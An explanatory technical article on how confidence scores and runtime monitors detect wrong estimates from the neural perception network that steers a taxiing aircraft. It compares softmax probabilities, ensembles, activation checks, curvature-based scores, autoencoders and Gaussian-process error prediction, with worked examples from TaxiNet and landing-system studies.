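# Runtime Confidence Estimation for Neural Perception in Aircraft Taxiing

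## Steering an aircraft on the ground with a neural network, and what a confidence score is for

Taxiing is the movement of an aircraft on the ground under its own power, between the gate and the runway. Autopilots control most of an airliner's flight, but pilots still steer by hand on the ground, following a centreline painted on the taxiway. Boeing and Airbus have each built experimental systems that could take over this steering. In Boeing's design, a camera photographs the taxiway, a neural network called the perception network uses the photograph to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from labelled examples instead of following rules written by an engineer.

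Perception networks make mistakes, and a wrong estimate looks just like a right one because both are pairs of numbers. Engineers therefore add a monitor, which runs alongside the network and computes a confidence score for each estimate. The score is meant to indicate how far the aircraft can rely on that estimate. When the score is low, the aircraft can use a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or switching to another controller. Judging an estimate is difficult because the monitor doesn't have the aircraft's true position to compare it with.

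### How far automated taxiing has come

No airline relies on such a system today, though Airbus has tried several on real vehicles. Its ATTOL project (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) began in 2018 and ended with a commercial aircraft taxiing, taking off and landing by image recognition, which the company called a world first. According to AviTrader, about 450 of the project's 500-odd test flights only gathered video for the algorithms, and six tested the autonomous functions. In January 2023 the company's research subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, started the DragonFly trials of taxi assistance for pilots on an A350-1000 test aircraft (Airbus, 2023).

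The successor, Optimate, was tested mostly on a truck. Airbus (2024) described it as an A350 cockpit on wheels, with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by laser) combined with satellite and inertial positioning. FlightGlobal (2025) reported that the truck simulated a gate departure at Toulouse and taxied automatically across the airfield while in contact with the control tower, and that an A350 fitted with the same technology went through ground tests in real traffic. The truck later moved among airliners at Paris Charles de Gaulle. By June 2026 the project had logged more than 400 hours of testing, which Euronews (2026) said was meant to try out functions before deciding which could go onto current or future aircraft. Airbus (2026) said that month that the final step, a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350, was still to come and would precede any decision on industrialisation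 and certification.

Airbus announced on 8 October 2026 that Optimate had finished its test campaign. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports a total of 500 hours on the tarmac over three years.

Optimate's engineers said that finding the aircraft's position is the hard part of automated taxiing. Jonathan Rigaud, who led the project, told FlightGlobal that GPS does not locate an aircraft with enough robustness and integrity. Pierre Bizet, a flight operations engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that automated taxiing needs positions accurate to the centimetre, whereas avoiding collisions in flight needs accuracy only to within metres. He also called for very high integrity, which in navigation includes a system's ability to warn users in time when they should not rely on its position. A confidence monitor is meant to provide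 such a warning for a neural network. Airbus's June 2026 account of its automation research covers collision avoidance, safeguards against straying onto a runway and a virtual assistant for the crew, but not how the aircraft would detect a wrong output from its perception software. Airbus representatives also declined to give Aerospace America any results from the Paris tests or to say how they would measure success. Most published research on confidence in taxiing concerns another system, Boeing's TaxiNet.

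### One image through the loop

Boeing developed TaxiNet for a programme on assured autonomy run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested a version in a flight simulator with a forward-facing camera on the right wing (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), each image is 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers in total, and the network passes these through 24 layers to produce two numbers. The layers include five convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns such as the edge of a painted line, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, which combine those patterns.

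The cross-track error (CTE) is the sideways distance in metres between the aircraft and the centreline. The heading error (HE) is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the line. In both names, "error" means the aircraft's deviation from the line, not a mistake by the network, which can estimate a CTE of 2 metres perfectly. Boeing's *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway*, a patent on a similar system with a camera on each wing, gives CTE a sign, so an aircraft 1 metre to the right of the line has a CTE of 1.0 and one 1.2 metres to the left has a CTE of −1.2.

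The aircraft's true state is s = (CTE, HE). The camera takes an image that depends on s, and the network uses the image to produce an estimate ŝ. A handwritten controller uses ŝ to choose an action a, the steering angle, and the aircraft rolls forward to a new state s′ that depends on s and a. The camera then takes the next image from the new position, and the cycle repeats. Because the controller uses ŝ rather than s, any error in the estimate affects where the aircraft goes next.

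The longer a gap lasts, the more harm it does. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 10 metres per second, pointing 5 degrees away from the line, while the network keeps reporting that it is centred and straight. The controller makes no correction, and the aircraft moves sideways by about 0.87 metres every second. In the simulator study, Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a limit this aircraft would break in under two seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues count the aircraft as off the taxiway at 8 metres, which it would reach in about nine seconds. A single bad estimate between good ones does far less harm, because the controller can correct the aircraft's path after the next image. The method in Boeing's patent also adjusts each new CTE estimate using earlier ones, which can damp an isolated jump but helps little when a run of estimates is wrong in the same direction.

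### Why nobody can observe the error directly

During development, the network's error is easy to measure. Boeing's patent pairs each set of training images with a measured distance from the centreline, which can come from a high-accuracy GPS unit. The error is the network's estimate minus that distance. A simulator makes this even easier because it has the aircraft's exact position at every moment. Fremont and colleagues could therefore rerun the tests that had gone badly with the true values in place of TaxiNet's estimates. All of them succeeded, so the network had caused the earlier problems, not the steering.

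In operation, that comparison is not available. According to the patent, even the best GPS has limited accuracy and can lose its signal through weather or interference. An aircraft with an instrument good enough to check every estimate could steer by that instrument instead of the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a network is used because the system may have no access to its actual state.

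A less accurate source, such as a satellite position good to 3 metres, could still expose an estimate that was 10 metres out. However, it could not show whether the aircraft was 1 metre or 2 metres from the line, which matters when the limit is 1.5 metres. To detect errors this small, the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence: the image, the network's outputs and internal workings, or how the estimates change over time. A confidence score is therefore also an estimate and can be wrong.

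### Four meanings of "confidence"

The form of the score depends on the kind of network. A classifier chooses among a fixed set of classes, and its score is a probability for the class it chose. For example, a version of TaxiNet that only classified the aircraft as left of the line, on it or right of it might give these classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for one image. The natural reading of 0.90 is that the network is right about nine times in ten on images that receive this score. That reading is correct only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right, and this can only be established by testing it on labelled images.

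TaxiNet is a regression network. Its outputs are on a continuous scale, so a probability of being exactly right makes no sense for them. The confidence score is an expected error, or an interval that should contain the true value at a stated rate. An estimate of 0.6 metres might come with an expected error of 0.3 metres, or with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 1.1 metres. These scores are in metres, so engineers can compare them with the limits of the taxiway. The interval from 0.1 to 1.1 metres lies within the 1.5-metre requirement. If the same estimate came with an interval from −0.8 to 2.0 metres, the aircraft might already be violating that requirement.

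The original TaxiNet outputs only its two numbers and neither kind of score. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted those numbers into a few position classes to make the system simple enough for formal analysis, but this sorting does not produce a probability for each class. They checked single images by extracting rules from the network and treating each estimate as passing or failing. This pass/fail check is the crudest form of confidence score, but it is enough for many purposes.

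A statistical confidence interval is different from a confidence score, though the same paper uses both. Suppose engineers test a network on 1,000 images and find 20 wrong estimates. The measured failure rate is 2%, but another 1,000 images would give a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 1% to 3%. The interval narrows as the number of test images grows. It describes the network's average performance and is the same for every image, so a monitor cannot use it to decide whether to accept the latest estimate. It also depends on the test images being representative. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who computed such intervals for the probability that the whole taxiing system meets its safety requirements, state this assumption and a second one, that the mix of images does not change over time.

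Finally, people use "confidence" to mean a pilot's trust in a system, which can be higher or lower than the evidence supports. A high score on a display may raise that trust without making the estimate more accurate.

### Missed errors, false alarms and unfamiliar conditions

Engineers choose a threshold, and the aircraft uses only estimates that score above it. They must also decide how large an error makes an estimate wrong, because an estimate on a continuous scale is nearly always off by some amount. Half a metre might be a reasonable tolerance. The monitor can then miss an error by accepting a wrong estimate, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one.

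Suppose the network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images. A monitor that rejects 40 of the wrong estimates and 95 of the right ones misses 10 errors and raises 95 false alarms. A stricter threshold might reduce the missed errors to 4 but raise 300 false alarms. No threshold removes both kinds of failure unless the scores separate right from wrong estimates perfectly. A monitor that rejected everything would miss no errors, but the aircraft could not taxi. The two kinds of failure also differ in severity. A missed error can steer the aircraft towards the edge of the pavement, while a false alarm makes it brake unnecessarily, perhaps with other traffic behind it.

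Both counts depend on the conditions in which engineers collect the images. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as daylight, dry pavement and certain airports. Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a simulator over what they considered its normal operating range: 6 am to 6 pm, six cloud conditions from clear to stormy, with or without rain, and starting points up to 8 metres from the centreline. A certified system's ODD would be a longer, more formal list of this kind.

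An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image unlike those the network was trained on. This differs from an image taken outside the operational design domain (ODD), because the ODD describes conditions in the world, while OOD is relative to a particular training set. For example, a taxiway with fresh strips of dark repair asphalt on a clear morning falls within a daylight ODD, but an image of it may be OOD if no training image showed such strips. A clock and a weather report are enough to detect many departures from the ODD, but detecting an OOD input requires some comparison with the training data.

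### Noise in the image and gaps in the training

An estimate can be unreliable for two reasons. The first is that the image does not contain enough information to determine the aircraft's position, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, when the wing moves during taxiing, the camera moves with it, so the centreline shifts in the image even though the aircraft has stayed on course. Lens flare can also hide part of the line. Boeing's patent describes adding artificial versions of both effects to the training images. This helps the network handle noise better, but it cannot restore information missing from a particular image.

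Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more training data can reduce it. On clear days, the aircraft's shadow enters the view of TaxiNet's camera shortly after noon and moves across it through the afternoon. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet's performance fluctuated strongly during those hours, even though the images were bright and sharp. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Retraining on a more varied set of images made performance steady throughout the day, even with shadows on. They do not use the term "epistemic", but the failure fits the definition well because better training data removed it.

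The original TaxiNet also veered off the runway where another runway crossed it, and the same retraining did not fix this. Both kinds of uncertainty probably contributed. The crossing obscures both the centreline and the edge markings, so the images hold less information than usual. Crossings also make up only a small part of any runway, so a general training set will contain few of them.

The distinction matters for both the remedy and the monitor. Averaging over several images reduces noise that changes between images, but does much less about a shadow that stays in view for minutes. Flare and blur occur in training images, so a network can learn that they go with larger errors and widen its interval accordingly. It has no examples to learn from when an image is unlike anything in the training set, so it can't learn how large its errors are there.

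## Confidence scores taken from the perception network itself

A monitor that used only what the perception network already computes would add the least computation, but the original TaxiNet outputs no measure of confidence. Engineers train a regression network by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the true values. This amounts to assuming a bell curve of the same fixed width around every estimate, and the network outputs only the centre of the curve. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) included a plain regression network in a comparison of confidence scores on TaxiNet. The network had to be given the same score for every image, so its score separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones no better than chance.

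Engineers can get a confidence score that varies from image to image by changing what the network outputs, comparing several estimates made from the same image, or examining the values inside the network.

### Softmax probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

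p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The confidence score is the largest softmax probability. For example, logits of 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.82. Calculating the score takes only a few exponentials, which is negligible compared with running the network.

To apply this to taxiing, engineers divide CTE and HE into ranges. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five CTE classes, each 3.2 metres wide, between −8 and 8 metres, and three HE classes of about 23 degrees each between −35 and 35 degrees. That study only sorts TaxiNet's finished estimates into these classes. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. The classifier's shared layers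 feed two outputs, one with five CTE probabilities and one with three HE probabilities. Scarbro and colleagues then apply conformal prediction, covered under calibration, to these probabilities.

The width of the classes limits what the score can show. With the 3.2-metre classes, a probability of 0.99 for the middle class means only that the aircraft is probably within 1.6 metres of the line, which doesn't establish that it meets Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. If the aircraft is on the border between two classes, exactly 1.6 metres from the line, the network may split its probability evenly between them and score 0.5, even if its internal values locate the aircraft to the centimetre.

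Softmax confidence can reveal an image that fits two classes about equally well, such as one with a blurred line, but it is much less reliable for an image that fits none of the classes. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that a classifier must choose one of the classes it was trained on, and training does not teach it to lower its confidence for novel inputs. The training loss rewards a high probability for the correct class on each training image but does not constrain the probabilities for images unlike these.

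The softmax formula can also inflate confidence on unfamiliar images. It depends on the differences between logits, which grow when the network's internal values grow. If an unfamiliar image doubles the logits in the example to 8, 4, 2, 0 and 0, the top probability rises from 0.82 to 0.98. A strong reflection with long straight edges could have this effect by activating the network's line detectors more strongly than paint does. Many networks use ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, the logits typically keep growing as an input moves further from the training data in one direction, so the largest probability approaches 1.

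Classifiers can be highly confident on unfamiliar images, but they are not always. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then showed it the digits 5 to 9 and pictures of clothing. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score based on how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread reached 0.958, compared with 0.965 for an ensemble of five networks. The classifier was usually less confident on these unfamiliar images, though nothing in its training guarantees that it will be on others.

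Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides all the logits by a constant. This lowers inflated probabilities for every image but adds no information about whether an image is unfamiliar.

### A variance predicted by the network

A regression network can have an extra output for the expected size of its error. For each image it then produces an estimate μ and a variance σ². Engineers train it with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which, leaving out a constant, is

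L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where y is the true value. The first term penalises errors that are large relative to σ, and the second penalises a large σ. Suppose the CTE estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres. If the network predicts σ = 0.1 metres, the loss is 10.2. With σ = 2 metres it is 0.72, and with σ = 0.5 metres it reaches its minimum of −0.19. The network can't predict its exact error on each image, so it learns the typical error for images that look alike. The method therefore suits noise such as blur and flare.

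Recent work on landing uses predicted uncertainty for keypoints, which are landmarks such as the corners of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a training loss designed to produce these predictions and reports well-calibrated uncertainties with sub-pixel precision.

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) add uncertainty estimates to an already trained network. They freeze the network and train extra layers to predict a 2 × 2 covariance matrix for each keypoint. The matrix describes an ellipse, so the uncertainty can be larger in one direction than another. The extra layers increased computation by 4% to 16% across the models they tested.

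Freezing the network avoids a problem with training both outputs together. In the loss above, the gradient with respect to the estimate μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². The network can therefore predict a large σ on difficult images, and training then does much less to improve its estimates there. Klushyn and colleagues also note that changing the estimates of an already validated model may require validating or certifying it again.

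After calibration, the predicted ellipses contained the true keypoints in ordinary landing images at close to the intended rates. In a foggy sequence from Charlotte Douglas airport, however, the network failed in several frames, and the predicted covariances did not consistently reflect these failures. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that uncertainties learned from familiar images don't account for gaps in the training data. The result is what one would expect of a σ learned only from errors on training images, though one sequence can't show how often the covariances miss such failures.

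### Comparing several estimates of one image

Different networks that fit the training data equally well should agree on images like those in the data but may disagree on other images. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both use this disagreement as a confidence score.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network T times with different units switched off, and compute the mean and variance of the T estimates. They need only one network, but it must have been trained with dropout. The running time grows with T. One pass through TaxiNet took about 2.1 milliseconds on the desktop graphics card that Sharma and colleagues used, so 30 passes in sequence would take about 64 milliseconds,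 during which an aircraft at 10 metres per second travels 0.64 metres.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each network, or member, estimates the CTE from the same image. The ensemble's estimate is the mean of the K members' estimates μ₁ to μ_K, and its uncertainty is their variance:

μ̄ = (μ₁ + … + μ_K) / K

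s² = ((μ₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ_K − μ̄)²) / K

The table gives invented estimates from a five-member ensemble for three images. The spread s is the square root of the variance, and all values are in metres.

| Image | Five CTE estimates | Mean | Spread | True CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.52, 0.48, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Rainy | 0.10, 1.40, 0.60, −0.50, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
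| Pale seam beside the centreline | 0.12, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

The clear and rainy images have the same mean, but the spread is about 20 times as large for the rainy one. A monitor with a spread threshold of 0.2 metres would accept the clear image's estimate and reject the rainy one's. The rainy estimate is correct, so rejecting it is a false alarm, but the members are so far apart that the accuracy of their mean is mostly luck.

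In the third image, a pale repair seam runs parallel to a worn centreline, 1.9 metres to its right. The aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the centreline, but all five networks measure its position from the seam. Their mean is wrong by 1.9 metres, yet their spread is smaller than on the clear image, so the monitor accepts the estimate with the highest confidence of the three images. If no training image contained such a seam, the networks had no chance to learn the difference between a seam and a painted line. Adding more networks trained on the same images would probably not help.

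If each member also predicts its own variance, engineers can add the average of these variances to s² to get a total variance. For the rainy image, predicted standard deviations of 0.3 metres would raise the total from 0.43 to 0.52. The average predicted variance represents noise in the image, and s² represents gaps in the training. According to the literature summary in *VOLTA* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found that ensembles separated these two kinds of uncertainty better than Monte Carlo dropout and two related methods.

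An ensemble of K members needs K times the training, storage and computation of one network. In the TaxiNet experiment by Sharma and colleagues, five members took 30.8 milliseconds per image, about 14 times as long as a single plain network. Sharma and colleagues computed the score by summing the variances of all outputs. For TaxiNet, this sum combines metres with radians, so a heading spread of 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees, counts the same as a CTE spread of 10 centimetres. Engineers who want the score to reflect the danger to the aircraft would need to weight the two outputs or set a separate threshold for each.

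Studies from 2026 disagree on how much these methods help. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares them on small photographs, including heavily corrupted versions. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration and distinguished unfamiliar images most clearly, while Monte Carlo dropout needed less computation and still did better than a single network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that five-member ensembles added little over one network, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The photograph study is the better guide to a taxiing camera because the other study used data about linked items rather than images, but the benefit of an ensemble clearly isn't guaranteed.

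Results for object detectors are more worrying. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method related to Monte Carlo dropout on detectors trained on ordinary photographs and then shown drawings, tattoos and other unusual depictions. On the tattoo images, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by about 76% and its uncertainty score nearly doubled, as it should. RT-DETRx lost about 69% of its accuracy, but its uncertainty hardly rose. The same was true of YOLOv8x, which belongs to the same family of detectors as the landing network of Klushyn and colleagues. Monte Carlo dropout performed about as well as the newer method on these unusual images. An uncertainty score that works on one network design can therefore fail on another, so engineers have to test it on the network they intend to fly.

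The size of the spread also depends on the method. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), ensemble members barely disagreed on familiar data from one regression dataset, while Monte Carlo dropout produced a much larger spread on the same data. A threshold of 0.2 metres chosen for an ensemble would therefore mean something different for dropout.

### Scores from internal activations

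An activation is the value a unit inside the network produces for a given image. The activations of one layer form a vector h, and a monitor can compare h with the vectors from the training images. The monitor usually uses a layer near the output, where the values reflect the content of the scene more than individual pixels.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the average training vector m, taking into account how much each activation normally varies:

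d² = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

S is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Suppose two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1, and a new image shifts both by 0.5. The first shift is an unremarkable half a standard deviation, but the second is five standard deviations and accounts for nearly all of the total distance of 5.02. For a layer of 10 units, like TaxiNet's last dense layer, the calculation takes little more than 100 multiplications. Another method measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector. It copes better with training data that form several separate groups, but the aircraft has to store the training vectors and search them for every image.

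Box abstraction replaces the distance with a pass/fail check. Henzinger and colleagues run the training images through a trained classifier and, for each correctly classified image, record the activations of a chosen layer as a vector. They group the vectors of each class into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster, storing the lowest and highest value of every unit. At run time, the monitor accepts an output if the new vector lies inside one of the boxes for the predicted class. This requires very little computation, at most two comparisons per unit for each box. TaxiNet has no classes, so engineers would first have to sort its estimates into position ranges or use the same boxes for all of them.

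A box also contains combinations of values that never occurred in training. In a two-unit example by Henzinger and colleagues, the training values for one class run from 0 to 0.04 on one unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the other. The monitor would accept the vector (0.04, 0.39), although no training image had high values on both units at once. Clustering reduces this empty space by using several smaller boxes. Making the boxes larger reduces false alarms from harmless variation, but the monitor then accepts more unfamiliar images.

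Another approach is to learn rules over neuron values. Engineers run the network on labelled images, mark each estimate as right or wrong, and use an algorithm to find conditions that separate the two groups. A rule might accept an estimate only if unit 12 is above 0.7 and unit 40 is zero. Checking a rule takes only a few comparisons. Because the algorithm also learns from wrong estimates, it can find a recurring failure on familiar images, which a box drawn only around correct cases may miss. But it can't learn rules for kinds of failure absent from the labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used rules of this kind in the pass/fail check they tried on TaxiNet.

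In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied box abstraction to a network that finds runways in landing images. They argue that researchers are wrong to describe activation monitors as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, because an unusual activation can also come from the network misreading an ordinary image. They therefore want engineers to judge these monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch, rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar images.

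The pale seam would be hard for all of these checks to catch. If the network's layers produce the same activations for the seam as for a painted line, h looks like the vector for an aircraft close to the centreline. The distance is then small, the vector falls inside a box, and the rules may pass it too.

### Curvature around the trained weights

Training adjusts a network's weights until its loss on the training images is low. Changing some combinations of the trained weights makes the loss rise steeply (high curvature), while changing others hardly affects it (low curvature). The training images only weakly constrain the combinations with low curvature. If the estimate for a new image depends strongly on those combinations, another network that fitted the training data equally well might have produced a different estimate. Curvature can therefore be used instead of the disagreement within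 an ensemble, and it requires training only one network.

Sharma and colleagues call their version SCOD. For a network with one output, and with the noise variance set to one, their score reduces to

U = gᵀ Σ g, where Σ = ½ (M F + I / (2ε²))⁻¹

Here g lists how much the estimate changes when each weight changes slightly. M is the number of training images, F is the average of g gᵀ over those images, and I is the identity matrix. The constant ε sets how far the weights could plausibly vary before training, and the experiments use ε = 1.

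For example, suppose a network has only two weights and its estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the strength of the centreline in the image and x₂ is the strength of a shadow. Then g is (x₁, x₂). If all 1,000 training images come from the morning and have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they determine w₁ closely but contain no information about w₂. U is about 0.0005 for another morning image. For an afternoon image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, it is about 1, which is 2,000 times as high. The score doesn't show whether the shadow has made the estimate worse, and it isn't in metres.

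The TaxiNet version in the experiments had about 11.2 million weights, so the full matrix would have some 125 trillion entries. SCOD compresses it with random projections (sketching) and keeps only the few directions in which the training data constrain the weights most. Leaving out the other directions can make the score too high but never too low, which is the safer error. Preparing the sketch took under 30 minutes for 30,000 training images (50,000 according to the paper's main text). In operation, the monitor must work backwards through the layers to compute g for each of the network's two outputs.

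Sharma and colleagues trained this TaxiNet on simulator images taken at 9 am in clear weather. They then tested how well each score distinguished images taken in those conditions from images taken under cloud, in the afternoon or in the evening.

| Score | Time per image (ms) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression output | 2.1 | 0.500 |
| SCOD, last 15% of layers | 7.3 | 1.000 |
| Local ensembles (another curvature method) | 13.9 | 0.842 |
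| SCOD, whole network | 18.1 | 0.995 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 30.8 | 1.000 |
| KFAC Laplace (samples new weights using curvature) | 106.8 | 0.994 |

SCOD matched the ensemble in about a quarter of the time when it used only the last layers, which depend more on the task and less on general image patterns. The test measured how well it recognised a change of weather or time of day, so the figures don't show that it detects every wrong estimate.

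A second test came closer to what a taxiing monitor needs. Sharma and colleagues measured how well each score separated large errors from small ones on images from the morning and afternoon of a clear day. SCOD performed about as well as the ensemble and better than the other scores that work on an already trained network. All the images came from one simulator and differed mainly in their shadows, so the result provides little evidence about how the scores would perform with rain, worn paint or a misleading seam on a real taxiway.

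## Confidence scores from checks outside the perception network

Every score computed inside the perception network could fail to flag the pale seam, because the network itself treats the seam as the centreline. A check outside the network can use other evidence, such as the overall look of the image, the known shape of a runway, or limits on how fast an aircraft can move sideways. Few of these checks are completely separate from the network, since most rely on the same camera and some take the network's estimates or activations as input.

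### Simple properties of the image

The check that needs the least computation measures a few properties of the whole image and compares them with their ranges in the training images. Dario and colleagues built one for landing that uses four properties, following a method by Torens and colleagues (2025). Brightness and saturation measure how light and how colourful the image is. Entropy measures how widely the pixel values are spread, so it is zero for a uniformly grey image and high for one with many different shades. Edge amount measures how much of the image consists of sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, such as the border of a painted line.

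Dario and colleagues compute each property for all the training images and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the results. They cut off both ends of each curve, for example the lowest and highest 1%. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four values falls outside the remaining range for that property. Using four ranges increases false alarms. If each range excluded 1% of ordinary images at each end, and the properties varied independently, nearly 8% of ordinary images would fail at least one test.

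This check responds to changes that affect the whole image. Fog removes edges, dusk lowers the brightness, and sensor noise creates edges everywhere. The monitor can reject such an image before the perception network runs. But it doesn't measure how well the network performs, so it also rejects unusual images that the network would have handled correctly. In the landing tests, it rejected almost every noisy image, whether the network's output was right or wrong, but missed most of the errors caused by moderate frosted-glass blur.

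The check can miss a small detail. The pale seam hardly changes the average brightness of 72,000 pixels, and its edges look like those of a painted line. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes another error that the check might miss. In simulation, TaxiNet gave wrong estimates when the aircraft was near the side of the runway and pointing away from the centreline, because little of the runway was in view. Such an image can be as bright and sharp as any other, although a large area of grass might push its saturation out of range.

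### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder has to rely on patterns that recur in its training images, and it should rebuild unfamiliar images less well. The score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x̂:

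e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Richter and Roy proposed this kind of monitor for a collision-avoidance system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes one for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. Its engineers trained an autoencoder on the braking system's training images and rejected any image whose reconstruction error exceeded a threshold. They used the check only for objects at least 10 metres away because its results for close-up images were too unreliable.

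Averaging over all the pixels can hide a small but dangerous detail. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pale seam covers 1% of the image. If the autoencoder's reconstruction has an error of 0.3 at each of the seam's pixels, the seam adds 0.0009 to the score. Coarse asphalt that leaves an error of 0.05 at every pixel adds 0.0025, nearly three times as much. A threshold low enough to reject the seam would also reject the harmless asphalt. Scoring small patches of the image separately would reduce this problem.

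The autoencoder might also rebuild the seam well, because a network that has learned to reproduce painted lines may reproduce other pale stripes just as accurately. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) found reconstruction error insufficient on its own and added a distance measured between the compressed lists. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) recommends compressing the image as far as possible while still rebuilding familiar images well. Stronger compression makes the autoencoder less able to reproduce unfamiliar features, but can also blur fine details of ordinary images and so cause false alarms.

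A single high score may come from a passing reflection, so some monitors combine the scores of successive images. The method in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce several slightly different reconstructions of one image. The monitor converts the resulting score into a p-value, the share of familiar images that score at least as high. It then combines the p-values into a running product called a martingale. One common version multiplies the martingale by 0.5/√p for each new image. An image with p = 0.5 lowers it by about 30%, while one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five. Four images with p = 0.01 in a row raise it 625-fold, enough to trigger a fallback that one such image would not trigger.

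### A second model that predicts the error

The perception network can still produce a good estimate from an unusual image, so engineers can train a second model to predict the network's error directly, in metres. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; work first presented in 2019) does this for CTE estimates in simulated taxiing. It uses a Gaussian process, which predicts the network's error on a new image from the known errors on similar images.

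A covariance function sets how closely the errors on two images should resemble each other. Asaadi and colleagues chose the squared exponential, which in its usual form is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the typical size of an error before the model has seen any data, and ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades as the images become less alike. If the training images X have errors E, the predicted error for a new image x has

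mean = k(x, X) K⁻¹ E

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K contains the covariances between all pairs of training images.

Suppose there is only one training image, s is 0.5 metres, and the network's estimate for that image was 0.4 metres too high. For a new image whose error has a correlation of 0.9 with the old one, the predicted error is 0.36 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. If the correlation is only 0.1, the predicted error is 0.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.50 metres. This second prediction is small because the model has fallen back on its starting assumption of zero error, and the large standard deviation shows that the network's estimate could still be far off.

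Asaadi and colleagues trained their perception network on simulator images from a clear noon, then ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons. They trained the Gaussian process on 600 of these images, chosen by clustering to cover different kinds of scene. Gaussian processes work poorly with inputs as large as an image, so Asaadi and colleagues instead gave the model activations from the perception network's first dense layer, compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of values that vary most.

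On other noon images, the true error lay within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, as a bell curve implies. It lay within two standard deviations 91% of the time instead of 95%, so errors outside that range were nearly twice as common as expected. In one clear-noon run, the model's uncertainty was very high for about the first 350 images, and even its wide two-standard-deviation band missed some of the true errors. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that the 600 training images did not cover this part of the run well enough.

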